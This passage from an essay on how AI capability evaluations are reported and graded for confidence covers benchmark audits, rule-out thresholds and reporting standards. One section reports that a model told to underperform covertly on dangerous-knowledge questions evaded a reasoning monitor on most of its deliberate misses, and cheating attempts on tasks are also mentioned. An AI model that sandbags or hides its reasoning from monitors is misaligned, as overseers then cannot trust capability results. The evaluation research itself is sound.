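Part of the gap is expected because METR warns that its tasks are self-contained and much "cleaner" than most paid work. METR also times people who are new to a task, and they take longer than an employee who knows the code. Time horizons may therefore predict results well on similar well-defined tasks but be a poor guide to how much research an AI system could do unsupervised. An evaluator who flags a time horizon as low-skill has to state which of these predictions the flag concerns.

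### Audits of individual items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that check whether a model's solution works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describe an audit of it that OpenAI published in February 2026. The audit covered the 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

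The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that models tended to fail. For the same reason, the audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions. But even 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full set, which is a lot when the leading models fail only about 20%. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, or about 96 failures. If most of the faulty problems are among them, the benchmark's errors could account for most of those failures. A later model that scores 88% might be better at programming, or might remember solutions that happen to satisfy the faulty tests.

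Epoch AI found errors on a similar scale in its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, so a wrong answer key rarely affected the score. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected tier and Epoch had declared it saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The errors would have distorted scores most towards the end of those 14 months.

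Flags on individual items might have warned readers earlier, at least for SWE-bench Verified. Jo and Wilson also describe item response theory. Like Keller and colleagues' simple mixed model, it subtracts a question's difficulty from a system's ability, but it first multiplies the ability by a number k that measures how well the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If the difficulty is 0 and k is 2, raising a system's ability from −1 to 1 raises its chance of success from 12% to 88%. If k is 0.1, the chance rises only from 48% to 52%.

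An evaluator with results from many models could estimate k for every item and automatically flag the low values. This would catch problems that strong models fail as often as weak ones. OpenAI's auditors started from a similar signal when they selected problems that models often failed. If developers had routinely published results for each problem, outsiders could have noticed the pattern and inspected those problems.

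Such flags would have been much less useful for FrontierMath's hardest tier in 2025. When models fail nearly everything, a broken problem gets the same results as a sound but very hard one, so the software would have flagged almost the whole tier. A flag can only suggest which problems to look at first, and someone still has to read each problem and check its answer.

### Flagging a weak element or leaving it out

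There is a good argument for leaving out an element that adds almost nothing, because readers tend to remember numbers and forget caveats. Lee thinks the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 did much to create an impression of accelerating progress, even though METR's staff had publicly asked people not to treat it as definitive. One of them, David Rein, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR partly follows this approach in its chart, publishing a public model's time horizon only once it has an estimate it can stand behind.

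But leaving results out also causes problems. In early September, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR says it has limited capacity and skips some releases, so readers can't tell whether it never tested a model or tested it and distrusted the result. A developer free to leave results out could drop the ones it disliked and call them uninformative.

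A weak element may also help answer a different question. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol can't show how it ranks against other leading models, but they are decent evidence that it can often complete software tasks that take a person several hours. Even with every cheating attempt counted as a failure, the interval starts at five hours. Old results can also become more useful if the evaluator has kept the model's answer to each question, because anyone with access to those answers can recalculate the score after someone corrects the answer key.

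When an audit shows that an item's answer key is wrong, the evaluator should correct the item or remove it from the score, and list the change. For other causes of low skill, it seems better to publish the result with a flag, keep it out of the headline and explain what other evidence supports the conclusion. METR comes close to this in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives all three estimates, explains why none is robust and names the other evidence behind its conclusion.

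## High confidence: ruling a capability in or out

A successful test can come close to settling whether a model has a capability. If testers watch a model break into a properly secured server, they know it can do so. Showing that a model can't do something is much harder, because a failure may be due more to the test or the testers than to the model. The same tests can therefore justify high confidence that one capability is present but very little confidence that another is absent.

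### Why one success outweighs many failures

Suppose a cyber task is so hard that a model with the relevant capability solves it in only 30% of attempts, while a model without it succeeds in 1%, through luck or a flaw in the grading. An evaluator who initially gives a 50% chance that a model has the capability should raise that to 97% after one success, but lower it only to 41% after one failure.

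This works only if the success is clean, meaning that the model used the ability the task is supposed to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a success that wasn't clean. The benchmark ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and asks it to turn them into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but on one task it couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI suspects contamination, so it built a second set of tasks from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws, which memory is unlikely to explain.

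Even a clean success shows only that the model can do at least this much under similar conditions, which Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound.

### Rule-in and rule-out thresholds

A rule-in threshold is a score at or above which a result counts as strong evidence that the model has a capability, and a rule-out threshold is one below which it counts as strong evidence that the model lacks it. In their reporting standard STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state any such thresholds, justify them briefly and disclose whether they chose them before or after running the test. The timing matters because a developer who has already seen a score of 62% may find reasons to set the threshold at 65%.

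Their example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A hypothetical developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. Science undergraduates score 60%, and answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping someone with real laboratory work, so a model that scores lower than the undergraduates is unlikely to be able to give that help.

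A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the capability, and it means more testing is needed, because a model can answer multiple-choice questions well and still give bad advice on lab work. The imaginary developer also states its main doubt, that about 30% of the questions cover techniques most misuse would not involve.

Easy tests are good for ruling capabilities out, and hard tests for ruling them in. An easy test can no longer rule a capability out once models saturate it, as Anthropic acknowledged about one of its biology benchmarks when it tested Claude Sonnet 3.7.

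### How much a low score proves

Suppose that half of 200 models have a dangerous capability, and that 5% of the models with the capability and 80% of those without it score low on an evaluation. Then 5 capable models and 80 incapable ones score low, so the chance that a low-scoring model has the capability is 5 in 85, or about 6%. A high score is less decisive, because 95 capable models and 20 incapable ones score high, which makes the chance about 83%.

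If there is also a 20% chance that elicitation failed, and a failure guarantees a low score, then 20 of the 100 capable models score low for this reason and another four because of the test itself. Of the 100 incapable models, 84 score low. The chance that a low-scoring model has the capability is now 24 in 108, or about 22%.

| Evidence | Chance that the capability is present |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
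| Low score, elicitation certainly adequate | 6% |
| Low score, 20% chance that elicitation failed | 22% |
| The same, with a test that never errs when elicitation works | 17% |
| Low scores on two such imperfect tests, with the same elicitation | 22% |

A flawless test would lower the figure only from 22% to 17%. A second low score barely helps, even if the two tests are otherwise independent, because it also raises the probability that the elicitation failed. To get the figure below 10% with the original test, the evaluator would have to cut the chance of failed elicitation to about 4%. At this point, money is better spent on elicitation than on more tests.

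The conclusion also depends on the evaluator's starting probability. If the previous model almost reached the threshold, an evaluator might reasonably start with a 90% probability that its successor has the capability. A low score, with the same doubt about elicitation, would then reduce that probability only to 72%, which is too high to rule the capability out.

All these inputs are invented, and real evaluators would have to guess most of them. The chance of failed elicitation has the largest effect here and is probably the hardest to estimate, so a report that rules out a capability should at least state the evaluator's guess at that chance.

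### From a low score to "the model cannot do this"

The invented report claims that the model cannot attack a defended network unaided. The main evidence is that the model failed all five very long tasks. This argument depends on several premises, each of which can be disputed.

The tasks must be solvable, and the grader must accept correct solutions. OpenAI replaced one of its tests of AI research ability after a review found problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. Having a person solve each task once, in the same environment, would catch most such cases.

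Ruling out a capability also requires evidence that the model attempted the questions. Models often refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like a failure if the testers don't separate the two. On a set of 60 biology questions, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score was 90%.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to correct for. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately missed. The same monitor had caught nearly all of its predecessor's. Astra was following instructions, so this is no evidence that it sandbagged in the real tests. But OpenAI concedes that it would probably be unable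 to catch covert sandbagging reliably. (Tests with planted capabilities are one way to find out what evaluators would miss.)

Next, the elicitation must have been strong enough. Barnett and Thiergart object that there is no principled way to tell whether it was. The result can depend on how long testers wait. Astra's attack on a web browser first succeeded after 29 hours, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

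For misuse, a decent reply to this is that evaluators only need to get more out of the model than attackers could, not its best possible performance. They can, for example, use versions without safety training or fine-tune a model for dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current evaluations achieve it. The advantage mostly disappears if attackers can download or steal the model. It also doesn't help with a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had discovered.

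Another premise is that the tasks are no harder than real attacks. This is a serious problem for the invented report, because each of its five tasks would take a specialist several weeks, while an attacker can look for a network that takes two days. The developer used this hard test to rule the capability out, but the model solved 83 of the 100 short tasks in its easier test.

Finally, a claim that the model "cannot" do something also applies after the test, when users may have better tools, more computing power or a fine-tuned copy. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that can almost carry out each component of an attack might learn the missing pieces from material in its prompt. The developer could avoid this objection by claiming only that the model did not succeed with a particular set of tools and budget, but that claim would provide less support for the release decision.

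### Whether company reports support their claims

In 2025, after the releases of OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, one outside critic argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their safety claims. The critic's main complaint was that the companies published strong results and declared the models safe enough without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

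OpenAI reported that o3 was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. But o3 matched or beat experts on most of the published biology tests, and OpenAI did not explain why it believed o3 couldn't already provide that help. Google DeepMind gave results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic stated that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the conclusion depended on. The critic had fewer objections to DeepMind's cyber results, which did seem low enough to suggest that the capability was absent.

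The other complaint was weak elicitation. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic cautioned that the two figures weren't directly comparable. DeepMind raised one of its own scores from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts.

The companies had a reasonable case in places. For one group of hacking challenges, Anthropic made a proper rule-out argument that a model unable to solve them is unlikely to be much help in real operations, because real systems are more complex and resist repeated intrusion. It also didn't claim that a capability was absent when it lacked the evidence. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the stricter protections for Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional".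 Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop bioweapons.

Some later reports answer part of the criticism. For Astra, OpenAI gives an indicative threshold for each biology test, explains where it came from and reports scores with and without the adjustment for refusals. These are the four tests for its "High" level, at which a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats:

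| Test | Threshold | Score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds three of the four thresholds after the adjustment, and as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High. OpenAI also warns that two of the four tests may be saturated. The report gives enough of this reasoning for readers to see where they disagree. It is less helpful about AI research ability. Astra fixed 78% of a set of real research bugs, which OpenAI describes as below its threshold for High, but the report doesn't give a number for that threshold.

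Anthropic now puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall risk assessments, according to *Section 2* of an outside summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had saturated many of the concrete tests, so the conclusions involved judgement calls. That is probably unavoidable when a company runs out of tests that its models fail, but outsiders will find it harder to tell what result would have changed the company's mind.

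### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI changed its wording about Astra's cyber capabilities twice within a month. A model reaches OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. Taken literally, this means only that OpenAI wasn't highly confident that Astra was below that level, which is compatible with a 10% chance that it was Critical or a 70% chance. OpenAI's actions were more informative. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal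 work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, which a company would be unlikely to do over a remote possibility.

By 18 August the wording was slightly stronger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. This wording points to some positive evidence but still gives no probability.

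On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The evidence was now mostly successes. Without expert guidance, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. Its first browser attack, which took 29 hours, was on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

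These individual successes deserve very high confidence. The classification deserves somewhat less, because the first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems and OpenAI describes two from its own expert-led tests. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it attack browsers, phones and cloud databases through unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The wording "We now believe" seems about right for this evidence. If OpenAI is wrong, the harm is some delay and inconvenience for users, which is a good reason not to wait for certainty.

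OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology, which required claiming that the model lacked capabilities at that level. Astra missed the thresholds on all four current tests for Critical. But OpenAI calls those thresholds preliminary, and it set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It also warns that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what the model might do. This evidence justifies moderate confidence at most, even though "does not need to be treated as Critical" sounds firmer than "cannot rule out".

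### One threshold reached and the next one not

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to make novel weapons. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic also treats the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the same protections.

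"We treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities describes a decision about safeguards, which Anthropic could make even if it thought the capability only fairly likely. "Not CB-2" is a claim that a capability is absent, so all the objections about elicitation and effort apply to it. A reader who takes both as equally certain findings will be too confident that the model lacks CB-2 capabilities.

The wording for an earlier model was more informative. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 report that also covers Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The report still doesn't give a probability, but readers can see that Anthropic was less confident than before.

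*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the same claim for the next version. The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach CB-2, but they think the conclusion depends too much on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing chemical weapons. They estimate that on one automated task the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model may have been under-elicited. They also found no sign that any third party had checked the conclusion. An evaluator could agree with the conclusion and still have less confidence in it for all three reasons.

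The meaning of "not CB-2" has also changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic narrowed the threshold in 2026 from significantly helping attackers to substituting for scarce, world-leading expertise. He considers this a weakening of the company's policy. Either way, the new threshold is harder to reach, so it is easier to claim that a model falls short of it. Under the older wording, Anthropic's own statement about Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers might have meant that the model met the threshold.

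For less powerful models, Anthropic can use a comparison instead of a threshold score. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research because Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation, and Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold either. This is a good argument if the testers elicited both models equally well. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, the comparison no longer rules anything out for Sonnet 5.

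## How confidence is written into evaluation reports

Anthropic chose to tell readers that its judgement about Mythos 5 was less clear than earlier ones. If a developer doesn't report such doubts, outsiders can't tell whether it had any. Several research groups have therefore proposed reporting formats that list what evaluators should write about every test. Most include facts that readers need to judge a result themselves, such as the number of test items. Few include a statement of how much the evaluator trusts the result, although medicine and laboratory testing have used formats with such statements for years.

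### STREAM's 28 criteria

McCaslin and colleagues designed the first version of STREAM for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They expect much of it to apply to other areas too, such as cybersecurity. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker and weapon the test concerns |
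| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of items and who wrote the answer key |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores with margins of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human experts' scores, or the reason there are none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it |

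Not every criterion applies to every test. Those for human graders, for example, are irrelevant if a language model does the grading.

A report earns one point on a criterion for meeting the minimum requirement and including all or most of the further details, half a point for meeting the minimum with fewer details, and nothing otherwise. Reviewers score each test separately, except on results interpretation, which they can score once for the whole report. Information published elsewhere doesn't count, even in the benchmark's original paper, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find the evidence in one document. They consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full points on every criterion.

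The points are for reporting, not for the quality of the evaluation. A developer that never compared its automatic grader with human experts can still earn the full point by admitting this and briefly explaining why. A report on badly designed tests could get a perfect score. This makes the standard easier to apply, because checking that a report includes a margin of error is simpler than checking that a test is well designed. A high score means only that readers have enough information to look for faults, and the evaluation may still have many.

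### Where STREAM asks for confidence

Five of the criteria call for something close to a confidence statement about a single part of the evaluation. One covers rule-in and rule-out thresholds. Under the other four, evaluators should give each score a margin of error, explain how much each test contributed to the conclusion, name the evidence that would have changed that conclusion, and describe any notable uncertainties or disagreements.

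McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample text for each criterion. In their imaginary report, the developer ranks its sources by how much they contributed to the risk assessment:

| Source | Rank | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Study of whether the model helps novices with a biology protocol | Primary | Closely resembles several critical steps towards a weapon |
| Attempts to get past the model's safeguards | Important | Shows how the model behaves under extreme conditions |
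| Public multiple-choice benchmark | Supporting | Allows comparison between models, but may miss practical ability |
| Test of academic knowledge | Minor | Gives useful context but is less relevant to the threat |

The imaginary developer also ranks evidence from outside these evaluations. It calls some internal tests that it can't describe publicly "important" and a review by six government experts "minor".

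This ranking is useful, but it describes how much weight each source carried, not how reliable it is. In the invented cyber report, the elicitation claim would rank near the top because the verdict depends on it, even though the evaluator has only moderate confidence in it. A reader could mistake "primary" for "trustworthy". Evaluators could avoid this by giving both a weight and a confidence grade.

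The sample text on disagreements comes closer to reporting confidence in each part of the evaluation. Three of the eight people on the imaginary safety team object to the risk assessment. One is more worried by qualitative observations from the novice study than by its numbers, another thinks the attempts to get past the safeguards were too short, and the third disputes the forecast of how quickly the model will improve. An outside panel then backs the majority two to one. Readers learn more from this than from the word "moderate", because they can see which parts of the evaluation are in dispute and why.

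STREAM is weaker on elicitation. It asks developers to describe their prompts, tools, sampling methods and computing limits in detail, because outsiders can't easily verify that the testers got the best out of the model. But no criterion requires developers to estimate the chance that the testers didn't, even though this chance can matter more than anything else when a developer claims that a capability is absent.

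The nearest substitute is a prediction of how much performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better techniques. For models anyone can download, developers should also predict improvement over 12 to 24 months. In the sample text, the developer expects users to get about 1.3 times the measured performance within three to four months. Such a prediction gives readers a rough idea of how much performance the testers may have missed.

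### Three model reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had worked on STREAM. For most of the tests, two of them scored the report independently and the group then settled any differences. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them.

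The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Each company could have improved its reporting by copying what the others did well. For example, only DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results on a virology test, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic included.

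All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed its conclusions. The last two gaps are serious for anyone judging a claim that a model lacks a capability.

Two of the cases that Reed and colleagues examined show how much a missing detail can matter. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications to DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, so the comparison isn't exact.)

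OpenAI's report gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published this recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. But the easier version may have been saturated, in which case the report should have given the identical scores a low-skill flag.

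These figures are now out of date. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and OpenAI's 2026 report on Astra fits that impression. They recommended repeating the comparison on newer reports, but nobody appears to have published a similar STREAM comparison of 2026 reports.

### What the card formats record

The Evaluation Cards platform from Reuel and colleagues warns when published results are missing settings and when scores from different sources diverge. It also measures how much of a benchmark's documentation is available and identifies whether the developer or an outsider reported the score. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. When a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers had recorded none of the basic settings, while the outsiders had recorded an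 average of 16.6% of them.

The platform also breaks scores down. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced problems in a version called MATH-500, so a warning can apply to that exact result instead of to everything called "MATH". This is the right level of detail for reporting confidence in each element of an evaluation. However, the platform's warnings may not reveal that a well-documented benchmark measures the wrong thing.

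Jo and Wilson also call their format an Evaluation Card, but theirs covers how the evaluator infers capability from scores. The evaluator explains what a higher score is supposed to mean, what skills the tasks require, and which sources of variation the analysis covers, such as changes in the wording of a question. Where possible, the evaluator also repeats the analysis under a different theory of capability and reports whether the conclusion changes.

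Jo and Wilson tried this on seven language models and eight tasks. The models' rankings were generally similar under average accuracy and under an ability estimate that accounts for question difficulty. But one model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. In another analysis, the models' estimated skill at social reasoning rose markedly once Jo and Wilson allowed for the possibility that some errors came from a lack of world knowledge. An evaluator has good reason to be more confident in a conclusion that still holds after a change of method like this. The card has no field for a grade, but the evaluator could easily add one.

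*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card should state who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The evaluators should explain their choices, assumptions and limitations for each of these. The card should also state what would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model.

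Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. Like the points in STREAM, these scores measure only how thoroughly the reports cover each subject. The average was 0.86. Reports scored lowest on the selection and payment of evaluators (0.15) and on access and resources (0.35). They scored highest on limitations (1.30), but they usually discussed them in general terms instead of connecting them to particular choices of method. A warning that "evaluations have limitations" may earn some credit, but it doesn't help a reader decide which of the report's results to doubt.

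Official guidance is less specific about confidence. NIST's draft AI 800-2 is for technical staff who run automated benchmarks, and the last of its three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. In its July 2026 guidance, which doesn't cover interpretation, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to document what each benchmark is claimed to measure and how accurate that claim is. An evaluator who does this properly has already written much of the justification for a confidence grade.

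### Grading certainty in medicine

The GRADE system, which many medical guideline groups use, rates the certainty of evidence separately for each outcome, as high, moderate, low or very low. The same trials might provide high certainty that a drug lowers blood pressure but low certainty that it prevents deaths, perhaps because few patients died during the trials.

In the standard approach, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find serious problems of five kinds, and explain each reduction. They can also raise the rating in some cases, such as when an observational study finds a very large effect. The five kinds of problem have fairly close counterparts in AI evaluation:

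| Reason to lower the rating | Meaning in medicine | Possible counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Researchers designed or ran the trials badly | Weak elicitation, or test items in the training data |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree without a good explanation | Two teams get very different scores for the same model |
| Indirectness | The patients or outcomes differ from those of interest | Puzzle-like tasks stand in for attacks on real networks |
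| Imprecision | Too few patients or events | A model attempts only five long tasks |
| Publication bias | Unfavourable trials remain unpublished | A developer publishes only some of its results |

The most useful thing AI evaluators could borrow is the requirement to give the reason for a certainty rating. A critic who reads "low certainty because of indirectness" knows that more tasks of the same kind won't help, whereas if the reason is imprecision, they probably will.

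The starting levels would be harder to borrow, because medical researchers have decades of experience with how different study designs produce misleading results, and AI evaluators don't. It might be reasonable to start confidence at high for a clean success and at low for a failure, since a model can fail for many reasons other than lacking the capability. GRADE also relies on judgement about what counts as a serious problem, so two careful reviewers can reach different ratings. But if both give their reasons, readers can at least see where they disagree.

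### Marks on single laboratory results

Environmental laboratories use a simpler system. A report on a water sample may list dozens of substances, and the laboratory or a later reviewer adds a letter to any result that needs a caveat. Each letter applies only to the result it marks. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's system, J means that the substance is present but its concentration is only an estimate, and R means that the reviewer has rejected the result as unusable.

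The letter U means that the laboratory looked for a substance and did not detect it above a stated limit, so the water may still contain a smaller amount. An AI developer could similarly report that a model did not break into any test network within 48 hours with a given set of tools.

Laboratories also mark results that fall outside their accreditation, often with an asterisk. Under the standard ISO/IEC 17025, an outside body assesses whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular kinds of test. Accreditation rules require an accredited laboratory to clearly identify results from any other tests in the same report. The mark means that the outside body hasn't confirmed the laboratory's competence in that test, not that the result is wrong. AI capability testing has no comparable, widely accepted system of accreditation, but a developer could still mark results from private tests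 that nobody outside the company has reviewed.

### The invented report with grades

If the developer of the invented report adopted these ideas, it would grade each claim, give the main reason for the grade, name a baseline and state what would change the grade.

| Claim | Grade | Main reason | Baseline | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model solved 83 of 100 short tasks. | High confidence | Staff checked the tasks and the grading by hand. | The trend line predicted 82. | An audit finds several wrong answer keys. |
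| The model solved none of five very long tasks. | High confidence in the count; low-skill flag | Staff confirmed all five failures, but five tasks are very few. | Both earlier models also solved none. | A comparable model solves some of them, which would make a failure more informative. |
| Elicitation was adequate. | Moderate confidence | Testers spent two weeks tuning prompts on separate tasks, but no outside team tried. | With default prompts and tools, the model solved 71 short tasks. | An outside team gets the same model to solve a very long task. |
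| The model cannot attack a defended network unaided. | Low confidence | The claim depends on five failures, and some real networks may be easier targets than the tasks. | The developer made the same claim about the previous model. | Testers try the model on realistic copies of company networks. |
| The next model will solve at least one very long task within six months. | 60%, with low confidence | The developer has data from only two earlier models. | If nothing changes, the next model will solve none. | Testers rerun the tasks with ten times the computing budget. |

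The defended-network claim looks awkward in the table because "low confidence" appears beside the word "cannot". A developer who has to report it this way may prefer to make a narrower claim about the tools and budget it used.

The long-task row has two marks because the evaluator is sure that the model failed but doesn't think the failure is much evidence of what the model can do. If the table had only one column of grades and no flag, readers would see "high confidence" and miss that doubt.

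The verdict that the model's cyber risk is low enough for release has no row, since its grade depends on how the others combine.

### When the reason for a grade is sensitive

Some of these reasons may be dangerous to publish. If an evaluator has low confidence in a biology result because the model refused certain questions, an explanation of how to get past the refusals could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, drawn from discussions among an industry group's members and outside experts, proposes three levels of disclosure:

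| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Detailed threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of results |
| 3 | Only those responsible for managing the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, private datasets |

Under this scheme, the public could see the grades and a general statement of limitations, but often not the full reasoning. Details of elicitation belong to the middle tier, although the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many experts would publish them. It suggests that developers could instead disclose how many hours they spent on elicitation, or that they gave the model tools. This is better than nothing, but a developer could spend 200 hours on elicitation and still do it poorly.

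The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. They have a good case, because outsiders need the details most for these claims. Publishing how the testers tried and failed to elicit the capability should reveal little that is dangerous if the claim is true. If it is false, publication could be risky, but it would also give outsiders a chance to find the mistake.

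STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, lets a developer keep dangerous details private without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. Readers then don't have to rely on the developer's word. In the invented report, the developer could publish "moderate confidence" in its elicitation, withhold the prompts, and include an institute's confirmation that they were consistent with good practice. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the developer withheld a reason for its confidence because publishing it would be dangerous or because it would be embarrassing.

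Occasionally the grade itself is sensitive. "Low confidence" beside the safeguards against one type of pathogen would show attackers which safeguards to target. The Forum suggests keeping specific weaknesses private until the developer fixes them or a set period, such as 12 months, passes. In the meantime, the report could mark the grade as withheld so that readers know something has been left out.

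### Too many flags

A large evaluation may have hundreds of elements, almost all of them open to some doubt. If the evaluator flags every doubt, readers may stop looking at the flags. In the Evaluation Cards data, for example, a warning about missing settings would apply to nearly all the results that Reuel and colleagues examined. This is an important finding about the field, but such a common warning hardly helps someone decide which of two results to trust.

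A developer could also exploit this problem by listing one serious doubt among 60 trivial ones. It could later say truthfully that it had disclosed the serious doubt.

Reuel and colleagues handle the volume of information partly by offering two views of the same records. The technical view shows every missing field, while the summary view plainly describes what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Whoever writes the summary must decide which caveat matters most, and can choose badly. Laboratories limit clutter by adding letters only to the results that need them.

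For AI evaluations, a sensible rule would be to flag a doubt on the front page only if it could change the conclusion. In the invented report, a few wrong answer keys among the short tasks would barely affect the verdict, so a note in an appendix is enough. But if the elicitation claim is wrong, the argument that the model can't attack a defended network fails, so the flag for that claim belongs beside the verdict, in the same size of type.

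## How confidence in the parts combines into confidence in the conclusion

An argument that needs all of its premises can't be more certain than the weakest of them. In the invented report, the model's five failures show that it cannot attack a defended network only if several premises hold. Suppose the developer gives four of them these probabilities:

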